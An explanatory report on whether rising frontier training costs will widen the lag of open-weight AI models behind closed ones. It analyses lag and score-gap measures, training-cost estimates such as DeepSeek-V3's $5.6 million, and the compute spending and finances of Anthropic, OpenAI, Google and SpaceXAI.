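# Rising training costs and the gap between open-weight and closed AI models

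## The argument and the terms it needs

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A closed model stays on servers controlled by its developer or a partner, and outsiders can use it only as a service. The most capable models, including Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini, are mostly closed, and their developers spend far more than their open-weight rivals. According to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Anson Ho, Epoch AI, April 2026), these companies will soon have data centers that cost tens of billions of dollars each. Yet the best open-weight model is only months behind. On December 3, 2026, that model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. According to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, 2026), published that day, a closed model had first reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier.

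One argument is that this closeness cannot last because training runs are becoming so expensive that only a few closed developers will stay at the top, leaving open-weight models further and further behind. Much policy depends on whether that is right. If strong capabilities spread widely, regulating them may require compliance from a great many actors, as *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown et al., 2026) points out. Otherwise, a few wealthy companies will hold them.

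### Weights, training and openness

A language model is a very large mathematical function, and training sets its weights (or parameters), the adjustable numbers inside it. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion weights. According to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), the first stage of its training was pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens, which are pieces of text about the size of a short word. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after each batch of predictions to make the next ones slightly better. Most of a model's general knowledge comes from this stage.

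Post-training turns the resulting text predictor into something people can use. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and the training algorithm strengthens whatever behavior scored well. This stage is no longer cheap. DeepSeek-AI (2025) reported in *DeepSeek-V3.2* that the post-training budget of a later model was more than 10% of the pretraining cost, and the company built over 1,800 simulated environments for the model to practice in.

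An open-weight model is one whose weights are published, which lets other people run it and train it further but doesn't tell them how to make it. The Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI also requires the data recipe. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none of them included it. The term "open-source" is still used loosely. *Economic Incentives of Open Source Foundation Models*, for example, applies it to any model with public parameters, as do several of the people quoted below. The distinction hardly matters for the cost argument, because the downloadable weights are what compete with a closed model.

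Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and speculatively guesses that o1, the closed OpenAI model whose abilities R1 approached, took ten times as much. These figures cover only the final training run, which produces the released model. R&D compute also includes experiments, failed runs and the generation of training data, but not serving users. The compute ratio is the leading closed developer's compute divided by the leading open-weight developer's, and Epoch AI's essay uses a ratio of about ten. Algorithms also improve every year, so that each operation contributes more to a model's abilities. Comparisons across years therefore use effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms.

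The frontier is the highest capability that any publicly available model has reached at a given date. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) instead defines frontier models as the ten most compute-intensive at the time of release. These usually include the most capable models, but a model can use a lot of compute without being especially capable. Epoch AI suspects, for example, that xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 were inefficient for their size. Closed developers also have unreleased models, so the public frontier understates what they can do in private.

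### Lag and score gap

People confuse two measures of how far open-weight models are behind closed ones. The score gap is the difference in points between the best closed model and the best open-weight model on one index at one date. The lag is the time since a closed model first reached the best open-weight model's current score. On December 3, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had 368 points on the index Raschka used and Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337, so the score gap was 31 points. The lag on that date was 93 days.

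The score gap and the lag can move in opposite directions. On an invented index, closed models gain 5 points a month. The best closed model is at 120 and the best open-weight model is at 100, a score that closed models passed four months ago. The score gap is therefore 20 points and the lag is four months. Closed models keep up this pace for four more months, reach 140, and then slow to 1 point a month. Ten months after the slowdown, they are at 150 and the best open-weight model has just reached 140. The score gap has halved to 10 points, but the lag has grown to ten months. If closed models had sped up instead, the lag could have shrunk to two months while the score gap grew.

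The lag also follows a sawtooth pattern, which a single measurement can't show. It grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model is released, then drops. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, because no better open-weight model had been released in those 29 days. An increase over a few weeks is therefore very little evidence that open-weight models are falling further behind.

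### The argument, premise by premise

Written out in full, the case that rising costs will leave open-weight models behind needs five premises:

1. The cost of a frontier training run keeps rising fast.
2. Only a few closed developers can pay for one.
3. Those able to pay will not give the result away.
4. More spending buys a lasting lead.
5. Followers have no cheap substitute for that spending.

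Therefore the lag of open-weight models will widen.

Cottier and colleagues gave an early and clear version of the first two premises in May 2024. They worked mainly with amortised cost, which counts the cost of chips only for the part of their useful life that a training run takes up. By that measure, the cost of the most compute-intensive runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. If the trend continued, they wrote, the largest runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027 and only the best-funded organizations could finance them. They also cite a forecast of even faster growth from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who expected a single run to cost close to a billion dollars in 2024. *Sovereign by necessity?*, a paper on whether countries can build their own advanced AI, used the same trend in August 2026 to reach a similar conclusion about governments.

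The argument so far concerns only who can train a frontier model, so it needs the third premise to connect that to who releases the weights. Meta could afford very large training runs and for several years released the weights of its Llama models. If every rich developer had done the same, training costs could have risen a hundredfold without open-weight models falling behind.

The last two premises are about whether money decides the race. Epoch AI's essay, the fullest recent treatment of them, examines how a developer with a tenth of its rivals' compute might keep up. It could invent better algorithms, but rivals with more compute can run more experiments and probably employ the best researchers. It could copy published or leaked ideas, but its rivals can copy too, and copying takes time. Or it could use distillation, which means training its model on the outputs of a more capable one.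 Ho thinks only distillation helps the poorer side much more than the richer one, and guesses that it shrinks a tenfold disadvantage severalfold without closing it. Yoav Artzi put the point more sharply in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* in July 2026, writing that if the claims about distillation hold, open models are largely "hitchhiking on bills paid by the closed camp". Distillation is a cheap substitute for that spending while it works, but it stops working if closed developers withhold their best models.

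The conclusion does not quite follow even if all five premises are granted. Suppose closed and open-weight developers both triple their budgets every year. Costs rise quickly, but the ratio between the two groups' compute stays the same, and open-weight developers always take the same time to reach the closed developers' current budget. The lag widens if that ratio rises. So "only a few can pay" has to mean that high costs hold back open-weight developers' budgets or push those developers out altogether, and rising costs alone do not show this. Epoch AI's reading of the record is consistent with costs rising while the ratio stays steady. Ho weakly guesses that the overall compute gap between American and Chinese developers (most of the leading open-weight ones are Chinese) has not changed much, and that the capability gap has held roughly steady for that reason.

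### Three conclusions, and who draws them

Discussions of the argument tend to conflate three forecasts. The first is that the lag widens, with open-weight models going from a few months behind now to a year or more behind later. The second is that the lag stays constant and open-weight models never catch up. The third and most drastic is that open-weight models stop improving. The lag would then grow by a month every month, which is the fastest it can grow unless open-weight models disappear or get worse. If the lag grows more slowly than that, open-weight models can still be getting better every year.

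The best-known statement of the constant lag is Nathan Lambert's *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (2026). Lambert writes the newsletter Interconnects and works on the Olmo open models at the research institute Ai2. In February 2026 he put the gap at about six months, described it as holding steady, and called a continued lag of six to nine months the most likely outcome by far. This surprised him, because he and many other experts would have expected the gap to grow visibly, given how much more the American companies have to spend. *Sovereign by necessity?* reaches much the same conclusion for governments, on the grounds that a determined state can always build a model as good as the previous year's.

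Others think the gap is widening, including some of the people with the most reason to deny it. In December 2025 DeepSeek-AI wrote that the gap between closed and open models "appears to be widening", and listed too little post-training compute as one of three causes. (The same paper presents DeepSeek's new model as comparable to GPT-5, so it partly describes a problem the company claimed to be fixing.) A month later, at the AGI-Next summit in Beijing (January 10, 2026, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*), Tang Jie, the founder of the Chinese open-weight developer Zhipu, said that the gap between the United States and China may be growing. At the same event, Lin Junyang (Justin Lin), then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, gave Chinese companies less than a 20% chance of overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years, as The Decoder's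 *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* reported. People cite the two remarks together, but Lin's forecast is about overtaking and would hold even if the gap stayed constant.

Lambert had shifted his position by April. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), he expected American developers of closed models to draw clearly ahead, and said the long-run question was more about economics than ability. His reasoning is close to the cost argument. He expected Chinese open-weight developers to run into funding trouble, perhaps before the end of 2026, and the effects to appear in their models three to nine months later. On that timetable, the prediction may not be settled until well into 2027.

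A fourth group thinks the lag is shrinking, or at least that limited compute has not stopped followers from staying close. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), written for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, credits China's open ecosystem with letting its developers innovate near the frontier despite severe limits on compute. When Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* called the model a threat to the case for spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), written for the research firm SemiAnalysis in August, argues that the gap moves in cycles. A closed developer opens a new era, the others work out how it was done, and each time they need about half as long. Open-weight models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model and 4.8 months to match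 Claude Opus 4.5, which the paper says began the era of AI agents. This counts against the argument, but it measures the time needed to match the *first* model of an era, and by then the closed frontier has moved on.

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) makes the most theoretical objection and shows why the two measures of distance need separate names. It compares a developer that always spends $1,000 on training with one that starts at the same sum and raises it about 3.6-fold a year. For both, hardware gets 1.4 times cheaper and algorithms 2.8 times better each year, so the fixed budget buys about 3.9 times more effective compute every year, while the growing one buys about 14 times more. Because returns to compute diminish, the difference in how well the two developers' models predict text first rises and then shrinks toward zero. The paper concludes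 that even exponentially greater spending will eventually bring little advantage.

That claim is about the score gap. Under the same growth rates, the poorer developer falls further behind in time. After ten years it has the effective compute that the richer one had at a little over five, so it is nearly five years behind, and after twenty years it is nearly ten years behind. The same model therefore predicts that scores converge while the lag widens forever, and which of these matters depends on the use. A year later, Fogelson and colleagues, including all three of the earlier paper's authors, showed that convergence is guaranteed only on measures with a ceiling, such as the share of test questions a model gets right. On measures without one, such as the length of task a model can complete, the richer developer can keep or extend its lead.

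By the same arithmetic, open-weight models are unlikely to stop improving, since even a fixed budget buys better models as long as hardware and shared algorithms advance. None of the people named here predicts a standstill. The closest is a scenario that Interconnects set out in June 2026, in which open-weight developers no longer have the revenue to cover growing R&D costs and stop trying to match Claude and GPT on general indexes. They would instead build cheap models for narrow, repetitive business tasks. Their models could keep improving at those tasks while falling further behind on the general indexes.

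## What a frontier training run costs and how fast the cost is rising

The argument assumes that the cost of a frontier training run keeps rising fast. Few people dispute this, but it is harder to check than it looks because "the cost of a training run" can reasonably mean several very different sums. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware behind GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, cost about $800 million to buy. They estimate that the value this hardware lost during the final training run, plus the electricity, came to about $40 million.

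### From operations to dollars

Most estimates come down to two formulas:

chip-hours = training compute ÷ (peak chip speed × utilization × 3,600)

cost = chip-hours × price per chip-hour

The 3,600 converts seconds to hours. Peak chip speed is the number of operations per second a chip could perform if it never had to wait. Real chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips, and utilization is the share of peak speed they reach. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes a utilization of 15–35% for pretraining and a rental price of $1.50–$3.00 per chip-hour. For the H800, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market, it uses a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second.

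DeepSeek-V3 is a good test case because DeepSeek published almost all the inputs to the formulas. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token. Six operations times 37 billion weights times 14.8 trillion tokens is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. One H800 chip at peak speed would take about 920,000 hours, so at 35% utilization the training takes about 2.6 million chip-hours.

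DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 2.664 million chip-hours for pretraining, which is very close. (DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic at low precision, where the chip's peak speed is higher. Measured against that peak, utilization was about 23%, but the hours are the same.) Teaching the model to handle longer texts took another 119,000 chip-hours, and post-training took 5,000. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, the total of 2.788 million chip-hours costs $5.576 million.

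If DeepSeek had published the model's size and token count but not the chip-hours, Denain and Wu's ranges would have given a pretraining cost between about $4 million and $18 million. For most closed models, outsiders don't know the size or token count either.

### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The figure covers only part of the cost of developing the model, although it became famous in early 2025 as the price of building one close to the frontier. DeepSeek's report states that the figure excludes earlier research and ablation experiments, in which developers change one component at a time to see what it contributes. It also lists no cost for staff or for collecting and cleaning data. Part of the post-training used material from DeepSeek's R1 series of reasoning models, and the figure omits the cost of training those too.

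DeepSeek's widely quoted figure of $5.6 million also excludes the cost of owning the chips. It assumes a rental price of two dollars per chip per hour for a cluster of 2,048 H800s, which ran for nearly two months. Epoch AI estimates the cost of the Anthropic-Amazon data center in New Carlisle, Indiana, at $35 billion for computing power equal to about 700,000 H100 chips, or $50,000 per chip. By a very rough comparison, DeepSeek's cluster would have cost around $100 million at that rate, about eighteen times the quoted figure.

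*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that some people have doubted the chip-hours reported for DeepSeek-V3. It points out that Meta used 30.84 million hours, eleven times as many, to train Llama 3.1 405B on H100s, which are better chips, and the result was no better than DeepSeek-V3. Nearly all of the difference comes from the number of weights each token passes through. Llama 3.1 405B is not a mixture-of-experts model, so each token passes through all 405 billion weights, eleven times as many as in DeepSeek-V3, and the two models were trained on similar amounts of text.

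*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates from its own scaling formulas that the training run needed 2.5 million chip-hours, compared with the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported. Its dollar figure was only $2.9 million because it assumed cheaper computing. These checks can't prove that DeepSeek's numbers are honest, because although anyone can count the weights in the published files, we have only DeepSeek's word for the number of tokens. Still, the reported chip-hours are about what a model of this design should need. The more important problem is that the $5.6 million figure leaves out some costs.

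Two published ratios give a rough idea of how much compute the $5.6 million figure for DeepSeek-V3's final run leaves out. Cottier and colleagues estimate that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run, which would put DeepSeek-V3 at $7 million to $22 million. Company accounts suggest a larger multiple. At the three companies that Denain and Wu studied, final runs took between 9.6% and 22.6% of all spending on R&D compute. If DeepSeek was similar, it spent $25 million to $58 million on R&D compute, including the final run. Some of this research would also have served later models, so the range isn't an estimate of what DeepSeek-V3 alone cost, and it still leaves out salaries. But tens of millions of dollars is a much better guess than $5.6 million at what a company must spend to be able to make such a model.

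### The trend up to 2024

The study by Cottier and colleagues is the main historical source on how fast these costs have grown. It estimates costs in three ways for 41 models from late 2015 to the end of 2023, each of which was among the ten most compute-intensive models when it was released.

The main method adds the amortised cost of hardware to the cost of electricity. It starts from the purchase price of the chips, servers and networking equipment, and assumes that hardware keeps about 72% of its value each year as better hardware comes out. A run of a few months uses up only a small part of that value, which is why GPT-4's amortised cost was a twentieth of the purchase price. This method produced the growth rate of 2.4-fold a year (90% confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9). On average, AI chips made up 44% of the cost, other server components 29%, networking equipment 17% and energy 9%.

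The second method multiplies chip-hours by the prices that cloud companies charge. Its estimates are about twice as high on average, because large developers own their chips or negotiate better terms. But the growth rate is almost the same, at 2.5-fold a year.

The third method adds experiments and the pay of research staff. It needs much more information, so the study applied it to only four models: GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B. Hardware made up 47–64% of the total, staff pay (including company shares) 29–49% and energy 2–6%. Counting experiments raised GPT-4's hardware cost to about $90 million. The number of credited contributors rose from 25 for GPT-3 to 284 for GPT-4, but the staff share of the total hardly changed because spending on chips rose just as steeply.

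The growth rate is more reliable than any single cost estimate, because if the study's estimates are too low by the same factor every year, the growth rate is unaffected. The amortised cost could be off by a factor of three or four for a model trained on GPUs, and by a factor of five for one trained on Google's own chips. Reported costs were available for comparison for only two models. For one of them, OPT-175B, Meta's training log implies a cost of $1.98 million, while the rental method gave $1.5 million and the amortised method $0.7 million.

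The study's forecast of a billion-dollar training run by the start of 2027 extends this rate from GPT-4's cost of $40 million. The forecast covers only publicly announced models.

### Where costs stand in late 2026

As of December 2026, no training run with a public cost estimate has reached a billion dollars. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* tracks the cost of the most expensive run in Epoch AI's model database. That record rose roughly tenfold between GPT-4 and July 2026, to hundreds of millions of dollars. It doubled about every year, a little slower than the forecast.

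The slowdown may not be real. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took 246 million H100-hours to train and cost about $490 million. It got the same cost from rental prices as from amortised hardware plus power. The forecast implied only about $310 million for that month. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 150 times the compute of DeepSeek-V3. Given how much computing capacity the leading companies have added, it seems more likely that outsiders can't estimate the larger runs than that nobody has trained anything larger. If costs kept growing 2.4-fold a year from Grok 4, the largest run of December 2026 would cost about $1.7 billion. A billion-dollar run may well exist already, but this is an extrapolation, not an estimate of any actual model.

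Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on November 5, 2026, gives a faster growth rate. Training compute for the largest language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year. Growth has not necessarily sped up since the earlier study, which began in 2016 and included image generators and game-playing systems as well as language models.

Training compute grows faster than cost because chips improve. Using more chips or running them for longer raises cost in proportion to compute, but better chips perform more operations per dollar. Since 2023, the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year. Dividing fivefold annual growth in compute by 1.49 gives annual growth in cost of about 3.4-fold, close to the 3.5-fold that Epoch AI reports. If compute grows fivefold a year and cost grows 3.5-fold, then over three years compute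 grows 125-fold and cost about 43-fold.

Chip performance per dollar was almost flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips came to dominate new spending. Longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, but Epoch AI thinks runs could stop getting longer after 2027. A longer run needs more chip-hours but no additional chips, so developers would then have to use more chips per run to keep compute growing at the same pace.

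An open-weight developer with a fixed budget can buy about 49% more compute each year, as long as it can get current chips. To keep up with the largest runs, it would also have to raise its budget about 3.4-fold a year.

### The largest runs and the best models

These trends follow the largest runs, which have not always produced the best models. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) points out that most leading models of the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. The largest runs were growing fivefold a year during that time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models of early 2025, cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, judging by comments from Anthropic that Epoch AI collected. GPT-4 had cost about the same two years earlier. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* noted that Grok 4, despite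 its large training run, was not clearly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.

GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably had a smaller final training run than GPT-4.5 because developers had found a cheaper way to improve their models. Until about September 2024, most language models used around 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New reinforcement learning methods then made post-training far more productive. Epoch AI roughly estimates that a developer using them could cut pretraining compute tenfold and get the same performance. In its illustration, $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new post-training perform at least as well as $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of the older kind. Scaling up the new methods on a larger model would have taken more time, data and experiments than OpenAI could spare with rivals so close.

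For about two years, the first premise was true of the biggest runs but only weakly true of the best models, at least counting only the final run. Epoch AI did not expect this to last. Post-training compute was small enough at first that developers could multiply it cheaply, but by one estimate it was growing tenfold every four months, a pace at which it would soon match pretraining compute. DeepSeek's own figures also show growth. Post-training took 0.2% of the chip-hours for DeepSeek-V3, and a year later its budget for DeepSeek-V3.2 was more than 10% of the pretraining cost.

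The growth since then in the final training runs of the best closed models is very uncertain, because their developers publish so little. Epoch AI labels its compute estimates by precision. Its estimate for ByteDance's Doubao-pro is labeled high-precision because it is based on the number of weights and the size of the dataset. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch AI worked backward from Anthropic's comments on cost to a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so using that range to estimate the model's cost would be circular. Its figure for Claude Opus 4 is "speculative" and relies partly on the guess that Opus 4 is a scaled-up relative of earlier models.

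Even with a fair amount of evidence, cost estimates span a wide range. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI had satellite images of the data center that OpenAI probably used. Its low guesses were 40,000 H100s, 90 days and $1.50 per chip-hour, and its high guesses were 100,000 H100s, 165 days and $3. Multiplying the low guesses gives about $130 million, and multiplying the high ones gives about $1.2 billion. The true cost is probably well inside those limits, since it would reach one only if all three values were at their low ends or all three at their high ends. For Grok 4, Epoch AI's figures for compute and chip-hours imply a utilization of about 57%, which is high for a run of that size. One of the two figures may be off, or xAI may have used low-precision arithmetic.

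### The final run beside everything else

The final run is also a small part of what developers spend on computing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024. It estimates that the final runs of the models OpenAI released or announced between April 2024 and March 2025, including GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and an early version of o3, cost about $500 million in total. That window is shifted by one quarter because models come out some time after their training. The $5 billion figure is based on press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown investors, which listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, the latter spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years and so counted $2 billion of research compute for 2024.

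In January 2026, two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai (the international name of Zhipu), listed shares in Hong Kong and had to disclose what they spent on R&D compute. Denain and Wu compared this spending with the estimated cost of the final training runs for the two companies' models.

| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
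| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%, which is a lower bound because Denain and Wu could not remove Hailuo's experiments from the total. Z.ai's share may be too high because its disclosed spending covers fees to outside computing providers but not hardware it owns. All three figures are shares of spending. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than a final run does, so the final run's share of operations is probably larger.

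These shares imply that R&D compute costs four to ten times as much as the final runs, well above the median factor of 2.2 that Cottier and colleagues used. The earlier factor covers the experiments and failed attempts behind one model, based on evidence from GPT-3 and other models of that period, while Denain and Wu count everything a company spends on R&D compute, including basic research, synthetic data and models it never releases. Developers may also be experimenting more than they used to. Sholto Douglas, who works on reinforcement learning at Anthropic, said on a podcast quoted by Transformer that developers experiment because they want to be sure their algorithms are right before they commit to a long and expensive run.

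The cost of the final training run alone can be a misleading guide to whether frontier AI is becoming more affordable. OpenAI probably spent less on the final run for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, but its R&D compute spending was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

For the argument about open-weight models, R&D compute is therefore the more useful measure of what it costs to lead. A frontier developer has to pay for the ideas that fail as well as the run that works, and has to do so again for the next model. Denain and Wu point out that if nine-tenths of the leader's spending goes on finding out what works, a competitor that learns this some other way could get a similar model for much less. They looked for signs of this in their data, expecting followers to spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits the pattern and Z.ai does not, but three companies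 are too few to draw a conclusion. The purchase price of the hardware matters mainly to a developer that can't rent enough chips.

R&D compute lacks the long public record that training runs have, so its growth rate is less certain. OpenAI's projected increase for 2025 was about 1.8-fold. Total compute spending, which includes the cost of serving users, has grown faster, about fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

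## How much closed developers spend and whether they can keep raising it

The argument's second premise is that only a few closed developers can pay for frontier training and the research behind it. At the end of 2026, at least four can. But the lag widens only if these developers keep raising their budgets faster than open-weight developers do, so how long they can keep doing so matters more than whether they can pay now.

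### What a gigawatt buys

Closed developers now plan their computing in gigawatts of IT power, the electrical capacity that a data center's computing hardware needs. Epoch AI says a gigawatt would power roughly a million American homes. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*.

In September 2026 the largest operating site was Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, at about 946 megawatts. By November the New Carlisle site had passed it with 1,037 megawatts, although Colossus 2 still had more computing capacity. Colossus 2 belongs to SpaceXAI, formerly xAI and now the AI arm of Elon Musk's SpaceX. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* traces the site's growth through satellite images and SpaceX's filing. The company started 110,000 Nvidia chips there in October 2025, had another 110,000 by April 2026 and added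 at least 220,000 more by June. That makes about 440,000 chips, each with roughly the computing power of two and a half H100s, at an estimated cost of $35.8 billion. SpaceXAI had begun clearing the land less than sixteen months earlier, compared with Epoch AI's usual figure of about two years for a gigawatt site.

Colossus 2 is very large compared with any training run on record. If all its chips worked on a single run, it could supply Grok 4's 246 million H100-hours in seven to nine days, depending on which of Epoch AI's capacity estimates is right. In ninety days it could supply ten to thirteen times as much, which is about the size the largest run would reach in December 2026 if growth from Grok 4 were fivefold a year. In practice, a data center runs many jobs at once, and Anthropic, SpaceXAI and the makers of the coding tool Cursor all use this one.

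Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt data center costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate, so the owner has to raise almost all of the money before the site earns anything. At that rate, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, which should reach 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028, would cost about $86 billion up front.

However, an AI developer doesn't have to own such a site. Between May and October 2026, Anthropic signed deals to rent up to $120.5 billion of computing from SpaceX through 2029, as Forlini reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026). SpaceX is renting chips to Anthropic even though Anthropic competes directly with SpaceX's own models. A company in Anthropic's position is limited by how much rent it can credibly promise to pay.

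### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's figures are the most informative because the company sells only AI and had to disclose its finances before it listed its shares in November 2026. It filed the latest version of this disclosure, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on November 2. The table takes that filing's numbers from *Anthropic*, a profile by the research firm Sacra. The first-quarter compute expense and operating result are the nine-month totals minus the second and third quarters.

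| 2026, in billions of dollars | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Compute and infrastructure | 3.4 | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| Revenue per dollar of compute | 1.4 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Operating profit or loss | −1.7 | +1.0 | −0.6 |

Anthropic's third-quarter operating loss was $567 million, which includes a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for a program that matches donations. Without that charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The other cause of the loss, short-term computing contracts, is more relevant to the argument. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on this computing, which "currently costs significantly more" than computing it orders years ahead. About half of the quarter's compute bill was at these higher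 prices.

Anthropic is spending nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute, a rate of close to $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in 2023. Epoch AI bases its estimate of fourfold annual growth on this history.

Anthropic also disclosed about $895.4 billion of future commitments, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. About $69.8 billion is due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026, about $447.5 billion before 2031, and nearly all the rest by 2045. The total excludes another $150–175 billion of estimated compute payments, as EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

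Even so, the contracts don't guarantee fourfold growth. At that pace, compute spending would come to about $100 billion over those same twelve months, and Anthropic would need new contracts to cover the amount above the $70 billion already committed. This comparison is rough, since a payment and its accounting expense can fall on different dates. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expected new contracts after reading the first version of the filing, where he counted roughly $800 billion of commitments.

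### OpenAI, Google and SpaceX

OpenAI spends more than Anthropic and earns less. It has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, which Epoch AI puts at three times its 2025 spending. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts its annualized revenue in August at just over $40 billion, up from $13 billion a year earlier. The journalist Ed Zitron made the company's 2025 accounts public. They show revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion, according to a summary in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Close to half of the costs went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing.

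Only an upper limit is known for Google's spending on its Gemini models. In spring 2026 its parent company, Alphabet, expected capital expenditure of $175–185 billion for the year, according to 24/7 Wall St. (2026). This also pays for cloud customers' computing and Google's other products, and outsiders don't know how Google divides the chips. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind, the lab behind Gemini, had between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch's median estimates put OpenAI narrowly ahead of DeepMind at that point, and Anthropic well behind.

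SpaceX raised $85.7 billion when it listed its shares in June 2026, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). That is more than twice the estimated cost of Colossus 2 so far, though SpaceX also has rockets and satellites to pay for. Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 to grow to about 1.5 gigawatts by early 2027, bringing its total cost to $58 billion.

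Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could also afford a frontier run, so "only a few" means about seven American companies. But money alone has not put all of them at the frontier. Peter DeSantis, who leads Amazon's work on AI models, admitted that its models "haven't been at the very frontier", according to The Next Web's *Amazon admits its AI models lag behind OpenAI and Anthropic*.

### Training and serving use the same budget

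These totals cover more than training, because capital expenditure pays for chips that developers use both to build models and to answer customers' requests. Working from press reports of Anthropic's own projections, Epoch AI estimated the company's 2025 spending at $4.1 billion for R&D compute and $2.7 billion for serving customers, so about 60% of the compute money went into making models. OpenAI's R&D share that year was probably a little over half.

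The $9.9 billion that Anthropic spent in the third quarter of 2026 covers both R&D and serving customers. Revenue had grown twelvefold in a year, so the share spent on serving customers has probably risen since 2025. At that rate, R&D spending would be about $24 billion a year if its share were still 60%, or about $12 billion if its share had halved.

Even at the lower guess of $12 billion a year for R&D compute, Anthropic could pay for a very large run. At the shares Denain and Wu found, $1.2–2.7 billion of that would go to final runs. The extrapolated cost of the largest single run in late 2026 is $1.7 billion, which is within that range. A run of that size would be a serious expense for Anthropic but would not endanger the company.

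### How revenue pays for the next model

The cost argument depends on closed developers using revenue from one model to fund a better one, which then brings in more revenue. Only the developer of a closed model and its chosen partners can sell access to it, so they can charge well above the cost of serving it, and the difference pays for R&D. This is harder for open-weight developers, because any company with enough chips can host their models and compete on price. In *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B*, written for SemiAnalysis, Brookhart, Huang and Patel (2026) expected Anthropic to invest its margins in new models that would extend its lead over both closed and open competitors.

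In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic earned $1.72 in revenue for each dollar it spent on compute for research and serving combined. Its operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used in the first nine months of the year. By Mowshowitz's count, the company had raised $141 billion from investors since its founding and still had $131 billion, so customers rather than investors were paying for most of its research. Investors still paid a large part of OpenAI's costs, at least in 2025.

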